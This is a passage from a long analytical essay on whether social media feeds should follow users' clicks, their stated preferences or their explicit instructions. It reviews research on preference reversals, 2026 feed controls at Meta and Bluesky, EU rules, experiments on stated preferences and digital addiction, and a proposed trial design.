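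Return visits are also less independent of engagement than they may seem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares sessions above and below nine length thresholds, from 2 to 38 minutes, and finds that people came back sooner after the longer sessions at all nine. At the 20-minute threshold, the median difference was about 2.7 hours. These data are observational, and heavy users may simply have longer sessions and shorter gaps between them. But if long sessions do cause quick returns, a platform that rewards return visits is still partly rewarding time spent. A method that separates fast effects from slow ones could discount a return within hours, but it would not protect against a lasting habit.

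Agarwal and colleagues answer that their method only has to point in a better direction than engagement does, on average across many users. They add that other research has found a link between value and long-term retention. One of the two works they cite, the Netflix paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, reports a correlation between retention and hours watched. This is weak support because hours watched is the kind of signal the method is meant to improve on.

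A better answer is to test for habit. A platform could turn off notifications for a random group of users and see which visits continue. It could ask a small sample of users, just after they open the app, whether they meant to. It could also watch for people who return every day but add break reminders to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people add these reminders while the platform is optimizing for engagement, the extra engagement is probably harming users.

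These tests would help a platform decide how much weight to give a visit. If people stop coming back to one kind of content as soon as the notifications stop, their earlier visits were poor evidence that they valued it. The tests would not show that a habit is bad for someone, since a person who opens a good newspaper every morning without thinking may benefit from it.

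## The case for letting users set their own feeds

Trusting behavior, trusting considered judgment and inferring a hidden value all assume that people have a settled preference for a platform to identify. Some psychologists and economists doubt that people always do. If Ruth has no settled preference between the documentaries on her list and the comedy she watches in the evenings, more data will not reveal one. Someone still has to decide which of her wishes shapes her feed, and supporters of user control say it should be Ruth.

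### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Students who chose the safer bet usually put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

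They explain the reversal by what people notice when they answer each question. When people price a bet, they start from the $16 they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose between the bets, they focus more on the chance of winning. Neither answer involves a delay, so present bias cannot explain the difference.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often work out a preference only when asked, using methods that vary with the question. This is less true of familiar choices. Most people know whether they like coffee, but few have considered how many posts about a distant war they want to see in a day. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* describes users' first thoughts about an ideal feed as "vague and unstable".

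If Slovic's argument holds for feeds, clicks, ratings and survey answers may each produce a different ranking of the same posts, and users may have no underlying ranking for these signals to measure. A platform that switched from clicks to surveys would then be choosing a different way of constructing preferences, though it might still be a better one.

### Judging a feed by opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea of an inner rational agent, focuses on people's opportunities rather than their preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people benefit from having more opportunities to get what they might want, even if their wants are unstable. Suppose a woman buys tea on some mornings and coffee on others and can give no reason. An economist who measures welfare by preferences has to work out which drink she prefers, while Sugden only needs to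 know that she can buy either.

On this view, Ruth benefits from a switch between a feed of documentaries and a feed of comedies even if she uses it inconsistently, and she doesn't have to prove that she meant what she asked for. A waiter brings soup because the customer ordered it, without deciding whether the order reflects the customer's deeper preferences. An instruction to a feed can work the same way, as a decision about what to show rather than evidence of a hidden preference.

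This is the main difference from the case for considered judgment, which gives reflective wishes priority because they are reflective. A supporter of user control would follow a request for a month of cat videos just as readily as a request for documentaries. Ruth's list becomes an instruction only when she asks the platform to act on it.

Sugden's approach offers much less guidance on the default order, which a platform still has to choose for users who never change it. Users also gain little opportunity from an option they can't find.

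### The controls in late 2026

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar case for user control in a June 2026 post, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He wrote that people could once shape their feeds by following accounts, but that this stopped working as recommended posts from strangers took over. In his account, the system learned from what people tapped and watched, and they had little chance to tell it what they wanted.

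Mosseri says language models have made better controls possible. Ranking systems represent each post as a set of coordinates that people cannot read, with similar posts close together. A language model can describe a cluster of posts as, say, "men's fashion". The platform can then show users the topics it has inferred they like and let them correct the list.

Instagram calls this feature Your Algorithm. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, a change to the list affects Feed, Reels and Explore together. Facebook has a version too, and in October 2026 it added a chatbot prompt that lets users make requests in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested".

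On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo." Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a show the user hasn't caught up on.

MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky, lets users change the ranking formula. They choose where posts come from and use sliders to balance predicted engagement against a constructiveness score, which rewards qualities such as reasoning and curiosity and penalizes scapegoating and toxicity. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August.

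In an invented example, a furious post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, while a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the user weights engagement at 70% and constructiveness at 30%, the furious post ranks first, by 0.65 to 0.56. If the user changes the weights to 40% and 60%, the thoughtful post ranks first, by 0.62 to 0.50.

| Control | What the user sets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
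| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Topics to add or remove | Changes recommendations across the app |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Topics, or a written request | Gives added topics extra weight for a limited period |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public written request | Lasts three days |
| Snooze (Meta) | A break from suggested posts | Lasts 30 days |
| Manage Topics (TikTok) | More or less of a topic | Does not remove the topic entirely |
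| MySky (Bluesky) | Sources and ranking weights | Changes how the feed orders posts |

Several of these controls are temporary or partial. Topics that users add on Facebook apply only for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Tapping Facebook's earlier "Show more" button raised the ranking score of a post and others like it only temporarily, according to *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (Meta, 2022). The 30-day snooze described in Meta's *User Control* at least has a clear end date.

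Meta also continues to learn from behavior. In a July 2026 post reproduced in Releasebot's *Facebook Updates & Release Notes*, Facebook wrote that people "show us what they want through how they use the app". It announced a test in which the app would open in full-screen video by default for some people it thought wanted more video, though they could opt out.

### When behavior conflicts with an instruction

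Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when a user's behavior seems to contradict an earlier instruction.

Meta combines written requests with its existing signals, so a request does not automatically determine what a Facebook user sees. In a hypothetical feed that scores posts by predicted engagement, a request for less true crime subtracts 0.3 from the score of every true crime clip. A clip with a predicted engagement of 0.6 now scores 0.3 and falls below a cooking video at 0.4. The user then watches several true crime clips that friends have sent, and the predicted engagement for true crime rises to 0.8. New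 true crime clips score 0.5 and return to the top of the feed, although the user never withdrew the request.

A user who asks for fewer clips and then watches one from a friend may have changed their mind, as someone who trusts behavior will say, but watching a clip is different from asking for more. A supporter of user control would keep the request in force until the user withdraws it, and would accept a withdrawal even if it came ten seconds later for no good reason.

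Trattner wants platforms to make clear, when people choose, the difference between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. "Show less" can adapt to later behavior if users know that it will. But a pause should last for the stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not end it.

He also wants people to be able to pause one interest without losing the rest, and to know what will replace it. Instagram's full reset doesn't suit someone who wants to remove only one topic, because the system has to relearn all their interests from later interactions. For the person whose friend was ill, a targeted pause would remove videos about the illness and keep the cooking videos.

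Firm exclusions make it harder to detect when a user's preferences change. If someone blocks news about a war during a difficult month, the feed stops showing it and so collects little evidence that they are ready for it again. An end date helps because the platform can then ask the user whether to renew the block. Trattner would also exempt search from the block, so that someone who pauses disaster videos can still look up a newspaper's coverage. A search is better evidence of a change of mind than a click on something the feed recommended.

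The platform also has to interpret the request correctly. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of a user who taps "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. The user may be tired of the cousin or of cars. Meta also found that some people like a post and then ask for less of the same, perhaps because they have seen enough. Written requests are less ambiguous because a user can type "show me fewer posts about cars, but keep showing me my cousin's other posts".

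### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control over feeds, but less than Trattner wants. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. A platform that offers several ways to order content must let users choose and change the order directly. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines that the EU designates as very large must also offer, for each personalized recommender, an alternative that doesn't profile the user, such as a chronological feed.

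Trattner points out that neither article requires a full reset. The duties he describes also do not specify how long a platform must honor a request for less of a topic. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms comply with the Act.

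Channel 4 News (2026), in *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, reports that Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature in November 2026. It also reports that the group Teach Us Consent now wants Britain to make recommendation algorithms opt-in, so that people choose before any recommendations begin. An on-off switch would give Ruth a new option, but it would not let her keep her comedies and drop celebrity gossip.

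### Helping people describe a feed

How well feed controls work depends on the instructions people give, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested whether an interview improves those instructions. The researchers recruited 400 Americans who regularly used X and asked each person to describe one feed they would like. They then randomly assigned people to one of two ways of improving their descriptions. One group answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then the qualities of a good post. The other group received similar written guidance and revised their descriptions alone.

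The system built a feed from each description using a fixed collection of Bluesky posts. Participants saw their first and second feeds side by side, in random order, and rated the top 20 posts in each.

| | After an interview | After written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

Among users with a preference after an interview, 62% chose the interview feed over the first one. They liked 56% of its posts and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the first feed. Some of the improvements came from asking obvious questions. One sports fan's first feed was mostly about soccer because the fan had never said which sports to include. Other users found the interview feed repetitive, since a detailed description can exclude most of the posts a person would have enjoyed.

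The interview may also have changed what people wanted. People who were interviewed rated even their first feed more harshly than the group that got written guidance, whose odds of giving a higher rating to posts in that feed were 1.36 times as great. The researchers suggest that the interview made people more exacting by having them reflect on what they wanted to see. Slovic might say that it helped construct a preference rather than uncover one, as a defender of considered judgment might argue. The ratings fit both explanations, but the finding that more people preferred the interview feed doesn't depend on which is correct.

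Each participant compared the feeds in one sitting, so the preference might not last through a week of use. Both feeds came from the participant's own descriptions, so the study does not show that people would prefer either to a platform's usual feed.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried a more abstract instruction. They had a language model label posts for 19 basic values, such as achievement and caring, and then ranked each user's X feed by the weight the user gave each value. The weights came from a questionnaire in an experiment with 141 people, while in another with 250 people, users set the weights themselves and watched the feed change as they did.

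The order of posts in the resulting feeds had little relation to X's own ranking. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (same order). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.06 means that the two rankings put about 53% of all pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Participants then had to say which of two unlabeled feeds followed their values and which was the engagement feed. They could tell the two apart, though this became harder when they combined more values. This shows that a platform can follow an abstract instruction closely enough for people to notice, but not that they liked the result, since someone can recognize that a feed reflects humility and still find it dull.

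### Who uses the controls, and whether they work

A writer at Social Media Today predicts that few people will use Instagram's topic controls, because most just want to open the app and scroll. Meta's experience with its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons supports this. Meta said in 2022 that someone might use the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day, which left it with far less data from the buttons than from ordinary interactions.

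People may want control over their feeds even when few use the controls available. In a 2024 study of YouTube, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Some low use therefore reflects poor design, which platforms can fix. Many people will still never open the settings, and Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for them.

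In 2022, Meta trained a model on plentiful data such as likes, then adjusted it using the rarer taps on "Show more" and "Show less". The model could then predict which button any user would press, including people who had never pressed either. This may improve their feeds, but it does not give them control, because Meta is still predicting what they want.

Audits of YouTube's controls have produced conflicting results about how well they work. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited more than 22,000 volunteers to use a browser extension. When they rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube different kinds of feedback. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected videos, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one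 topic and then try to clear it from their homepages. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos on average.

The methods explain at least some of the difference. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as usual, so their later viewing could work against their feedback. The automated accounts pressed the same button repeatedly and did nothing to contradict it. Together, the audits suggest that a persistent user can clear a topic from the homepage, but that an occasional tap does little. Both audits predate the written controls of 2026, for which good public evidence is still scarce. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and soon saw a clip with that label, but it showed skiing. Trattner proposes a better test, which would follow an excluded topic over time to see whether it returns early.

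### Heavy users and the algorithm

In a poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Heavy users may therefore want less of the control that critics demand for them.

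Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets the poll as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it, but a single poll cannot distinguish this from other explanations. People who already like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on them. Age may also contribute to the pattern, because it is strongly related to the preference for chronological order, and younger people may use social media more.

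The poll is a weak objection to user control, because people who choose an algorithmic feed are still exercising that control, and the heaviest users are divided. The results do count against making every feed chronological, which would suit many people badly. They also suggest that a feed can shape the tastes people later use to judge it, and Sugden's approach offers no obvious way to decide whether that is a harm.

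### Instructions also come from a mood

People's moods affect the instructions they write, just as they affect the films they choose. Someone who has just read about an election may ban politics for a month and regret it the next day. Hungry office workers planned less healthy snacks for the following week, and an angry user may make similarly poor choices about a feed. On Threads, requests are also public, so people have a reason to ask for science and not mention that they want celebrity gossip.

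This would be a serious problem if an instruction were supposed to reveal a person's true preference, but it matters less if the instruction is a decision the user can reverse. A platform can show a preview, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did, or ask again a few days later. It can also make requests private.

But a reversible choice does not help someone who wants protection from their own later decisions. Suppose the midnight scroller asks at dinner for the app to lock at midnight. If he can open it with one tap, he probably will. If he cannot open it until morning, the option he was given at dinner has removed one he would have had at midnight, and the platform cannot determine which matters more by counting opportunities. Sugden himself is skeptical that people generally want this kind of restraint, and in a 2017 article he questioned whether they really want nudges toward healthy lifestyles.

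A platform could let users choose at dinner whether unlocking their feed at midnight takes one tap, requires a ten-minute wait, or is impossible until morning. Their earlier choice would still restrict what they can do later, but only as much as they asked. The wait would also give the platform a better reason to accept a change of mind, because users would have to want the feed for ten minutes and not just for the moment it takes to tap.

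## Whether people are better served by feeds built on what they say

People who favor behavioral signals expect a feed built on survey answers to fill with worthy material that users scroll past. People who favor users' considered judgments expect them to click less on such a feed but feel better about the time they spend there. Researchers have begun to test both predictions.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

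In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking with 806 users. They compared the ten tweets it ranked highest for each user with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants rated tweets from the engagement timeline 0.06 standard deviations higher than chronological ones overall, but 0.18 standard deviations lower among political tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement timeline would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time when both were political.

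Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Yet people said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets barely more than the chronological ones, and they wanted the political tweets less. Anger may be part of the reason. Political tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline (by 0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (by 0.37 standard deviations).

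Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom people followed. Still, these problems affect the comparisons for all tweets and for political tweets equally, so they don't easily explain why the two results are opposite.

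### When people's answers rank the posts

A chronological feed doesn't use survey answers, so Milli and colleagues also built a timeline that did. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed less anger and partisanship than those in the engagement timeline, and had made readers happier. The ratings cannot show that people would value this timeline more, because the researchers used those same ratings to build it.

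The timeline became less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. A Democrat who wants fewer attacks on Democrats but doesn't mind attacks on Republicans would get this result by answering honestly. Ranking by stated preferences may favor views the reader agrees with.

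The small pool of tweets may exaggerate the problem. Engagement ranking had selected about half of the pool, so it may have included few civil tweets from the other side that readers would like. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

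*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found less evidence that people prefer agreeable views. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and engage as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged more with reliable sources in the mock feed.

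The measure classifies people as having a gap too easily, because it counts anyone who engaged with a low-quality type of post after giving that type one coin or none. An even split of ten coins among eight posts gives most of them one coin, so an indifferent person who liked a single partisan post would probably be counted. Kim and colleagues wanted to study how people explain the gap, so they excluded the four people who showed none. Their final sample of 20 therefore cannot show how common the gap is.

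In interviews, these 20 people arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional young users. Most were more satisfied with their own arrangement than with one that ranked the posts by total engagement. Their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did, and one participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the fictional user would see more than one kind of content.

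People may find it easier to choose a balanced feed for someone else than for themselves. The 15 posts also covered the political spectrum by design. The Twitter audit is better evidence of what people would pick for their own feeds, because its participants rated tweets that came from accounts they followed or that Twitter had selected for them.

### Ideal articles and actual ones

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which people read a system's recommendations and then judged them. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from how likely people said they were to read the others now or save them for later.

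In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each rated 42 articles and received one of the remaining ten as a recommendation. Depending on their group, they received the article the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models picked different articles. Except in the first and last rows, the table shows averages on a seven-point scale.

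| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Both predictions came true. People clicked less on the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but afterwards they felt better off and thought their time was better spent. Everyone had to read the recommended article, so these later judgments include people who had not chosen it.

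The "actual" recommendations, however, were also based on what people said rather than on observed behavior. Participants moved sliders to say what they would read, and the model learned from other people's answers about what they actually wanted, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated signal. A system that learned from billions of clicks might find much more tempting articles, which people might regret more or enjoy more.

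The comparison was also an easy test for the ideal recommendations. When Khambatta and colleagues simulated the recommendations with their training data, the ideal article scored 14.8 points higher than the actual one on the 100-point ideal scale and only 4.4 points lower on the actual scale, so people gave up little immediate appeal for something much closer to their ideal. A platform that already knows what tempts each user would probably face a harder trade-off.

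People shown the ideal model's recommendation rated it higher on whether receiving it would make them better off than people shown the actual model's recommendation rated theirs. The difference was 0.69 points before they read the article and 0.71 after. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People may have judged from the headline alone that finance tips were good for them, and the study didn't measure whether they later saved any money.

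On a real platform, people benefit only from articles they open, which could cancel out the advantage of the ideal recommendations. If the lowest answer, 1, counts as no benefit, a rough estimate of the benefit is the score minus 1, multiplied by the share of people who chose the article. For feeling better off, the two are nearly equal, at 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual recommendations and 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal ones. For time well spent, the actual recommendations score higher, 1.49 to 1.30. This estimate ignores what people would do instead of reading. In the experiment, anyone who declined the recommendation was choosing a random article from the same ten, and could not choose to stop reading.

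### Feeds people used for days

Two small studies let people state preferences for services they already used. In *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd wrote requests in their own words. A language model had simulated whether users would approve of each film given such requests, and the system added these predictions to its usual weighted sum. Participants felt more in control and more satisfied, and they did not engage less.

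In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a ten-day study on YouTube Shorts with 15 people from a university. Everyone could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, a browser extension also showed prompts about these preferences while they scrolled, and regularly steered the feed by simulating viewing and inserting videos. The other seven had to remember to open a settings page and start the steering themselves.

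| | With prompts and regular steering | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted videos as a share of the feed | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Wanted videos as a share of watch time | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to written preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

In the first group, the videos people had asked for took up a larger share of watch time than of the feed. One reason may be that people did not ask only for should options. Their requests included the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*, the history of the Beatles and the Champions League. A stated-preference feed therefore need not consist of documentaries that people watch out of duty.

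These results still don't show that the feeds benefited people. Barua and colleagues measured how closely each feed matched what its user had written, and found no significant difference in how much content people saw that they wanted to avoid. They call their results suggestive because the study had so few participants.

### Time people would rather not spend

People may also want to spend less time on a feed, whatever it contains. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates how much social media use comes from self-control problems, meaning that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

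A randomly chosen group of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit. Even so, 78% chose to set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature, which makes their wish for limits harder to dismiss than one stated only in a survey.

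A second random assignment tested whether using the apps was habit-forming. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Cutting back for a while seems to have made it easier to keep using less.

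Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the effect of the limits because use today also raises use later. In a simplified version of the model, each minute cut in one period leads to a further cut of 0.54 minutes in the next, and so on. A direct cut of 22 minutes then grows to 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48 minutes.

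The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, and it treats the person's earlier choice as the correct one. Someone who trusts behavior in the moment can accept every measurement and still say that the person who set the limit misjudged how much they would enjoy the evening.

Reports of well-being offer a partial check. In the group paid to use the apps less, an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people reported concentrating better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The payments, roughly $50 per person, may have contributed to the rise. In the group with time limits and no payment, the index rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance.

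In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that an option in a settings menu would probably do less than the surveys, which guided people through setting limits. The participants were volunteers, and short video feeds have grown greatly since 2020.

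The experiment shows that many people want to spend less time on these apps, but it doesn't show which posts they want to see there. A platform could enforce the midnight scroller's limit without changing its ranking.

### Platforms people would prefer not to exist

Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse a product and still get a lot from it. They put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $80 a year. Across American users this comes to $20.3 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

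Estimates of a platform's value usually take everyone else's use as given. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that these estimates leave out the harm to people who stay off a popular platform, such as being left out socially. They ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real consequences. The platforms benefited students by the standard measure, but caused a loss once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. They also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

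Someone can use an app and wish it didn't exist without contradiction. Suppose a student's well-being is 0 if nobody has the app, −2 if everyone has it, and −5 if everyone except the student has it. The student will use the app if everyone else does, and would need compensation worth 3 units to quit alone. The standard measure counts those 3 units as a benefit, although the student would be 2 units better off if the app disappeared.

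Using the app is the student's best choice given what others do, and wishing it away is a judgment about a world in which others act differently. The student hasn't given in to temptation, changed their mind or misreported anything, so this gap differs from the ones between plans and viewing or between answers and clicks. Ranking by surveys would not close it, because the student could truthfully ask for more of every post in the feed and still prefer that nobody had a feed.

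### Measuring benefit another way

Most of these studies judge a feed by something close to the signal it was built on. A feed will tend to do well on that signal, whether it is people's answers or their clicks. A fairer test would use outcomes that neither kind of feed aims at, such as sleep, knowledge or general well-being. Well-being surveys also rely on what people say, but their questions aren't about the feed.

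Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, measured several outcomes of this kind. They used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts, demoting toxic ones or adding reliable news. Researchers chose the alternatives, so the experiment does not test feeds built on what each user asks for.

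On average, the five alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so moving away from a platform's own ranking does not always reduce engagement.

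One of the alternatives added news, up to 15% of the feed, but did not significantly improve users' scores on a test of news knowledge. If users had asked for that news and then said in a survey that they felt better informed, a platform relying on their answers, without an independent measure like this test, would have counted the change as a success.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Far fewer participants answered the last survey than the first. The true effects of such changes could be larger. But no published experiment appears to have built feeds from users' own statements, run for months, and measured benefit independently of both answers and clicks.

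### A trial that could decide between the views

Such a trial would have to separate the effect of following people's answers from the effect of asking for them. The interviews in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* helped people find gaps in their descriptions of a feed, so answering questions might change how people judge a feed even if the feed ignores the answers. Most participants should therefore answer the same questions, but only some of them should get feeds that follow their answers.

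| Group | Answers surveys and writes instructions | What the feed follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Behavior |
| B | Yes | Answers and instructions |
| C | Yes | Both |
| D | No | Behavior |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of following the answers, and comparing A with D would show the effect of asking for them. Participants should not know which group they are in, and the researchers should ask them to guess at the end, since people who believe that a feed follows their answers may rate it more highly. The trial should last at least six months, because people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues.

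Each group would also need its own ranking model, because with a shared model one group's behavior could change the other groups' feeds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Among users who could receive the clips, late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and effects on engagement lasted for weeks after it. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system took these users' responses as a sign that they liked celebrity videos, and recommended more of them.

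Switching the same people from one feed to another would also be risky, because the first feed's effects could carry over into the second. In an experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), turning on the algorithmic feed made people engage more and adopt more conservative policy priorities. Turning it off had little effect on their views or on which accounts they followed, according to Nature Asia. The main comparison should therefore be between separate groups.

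Before the trial, participants would write down what they hoped to get from the platform, and the researchers would choose measures to match. Someone who wanted to learn about history could take a test, and someone who wanted to stop scrolling at midnight could wear a sleep tracker. Researchers with no connection to the platform would ask everyone the same well-being questions. Assigning feeds by college instead of by student would also capture the effects that people have on one another.

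Detecting effects as small as those found so far requires many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² people. Detecting the 0.09 rise in well-being among people who were paid to cut back would take about 1,900 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 17,400. A large platform could easily recruit that many, but a university team with a browser extension would struggle to.

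If group B rated its feed more highly than group A did but slept no better, learned no more and felt no better, defenders of considered judgment would lose their best practical argument. If group B used the platform less and did better on these measures, high engagement would be a poor defense of the feed that group B's had replaced. The measures could also conflict, for instance if people learned more history but had less fun. The trial could measure how much less fun they had, but people would still have to decide whether the learning was worth it.

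An average could also hide larger benefits for some people. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the benefits were larger for those who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down. Researchers should therefore decide in advance to analyze people who want to change their habits separately from those who are content. If only the first group benefits, a platform would have good reason to follow their instructions closely but little reason to change everyone else's feed.

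## How YouTube, Facebook and X have moved between engagement and surveys

Large platforms have run long experiments on millions of their users, mostly to find out what keeps people coming back. They have published few of the results, but others have come out through leaked documents, court cases and the people who built the systems. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. The paper distinguishes four levels at which a company can "maximize" something.

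| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the whole company or a team aims for | Daily active users, revenue |
| Team goal | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes worked, compared with users who did not get them | Change in daily active users |
| Launch test | Whether to release a change, usually after one or two weeks | Change in clicks and views |
| Ranking score | The order of posts | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

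A company can truthfully say that survey answers shape its feed while judging every change to the feed by visits.

### YouTube: from views to "valued watchtime"

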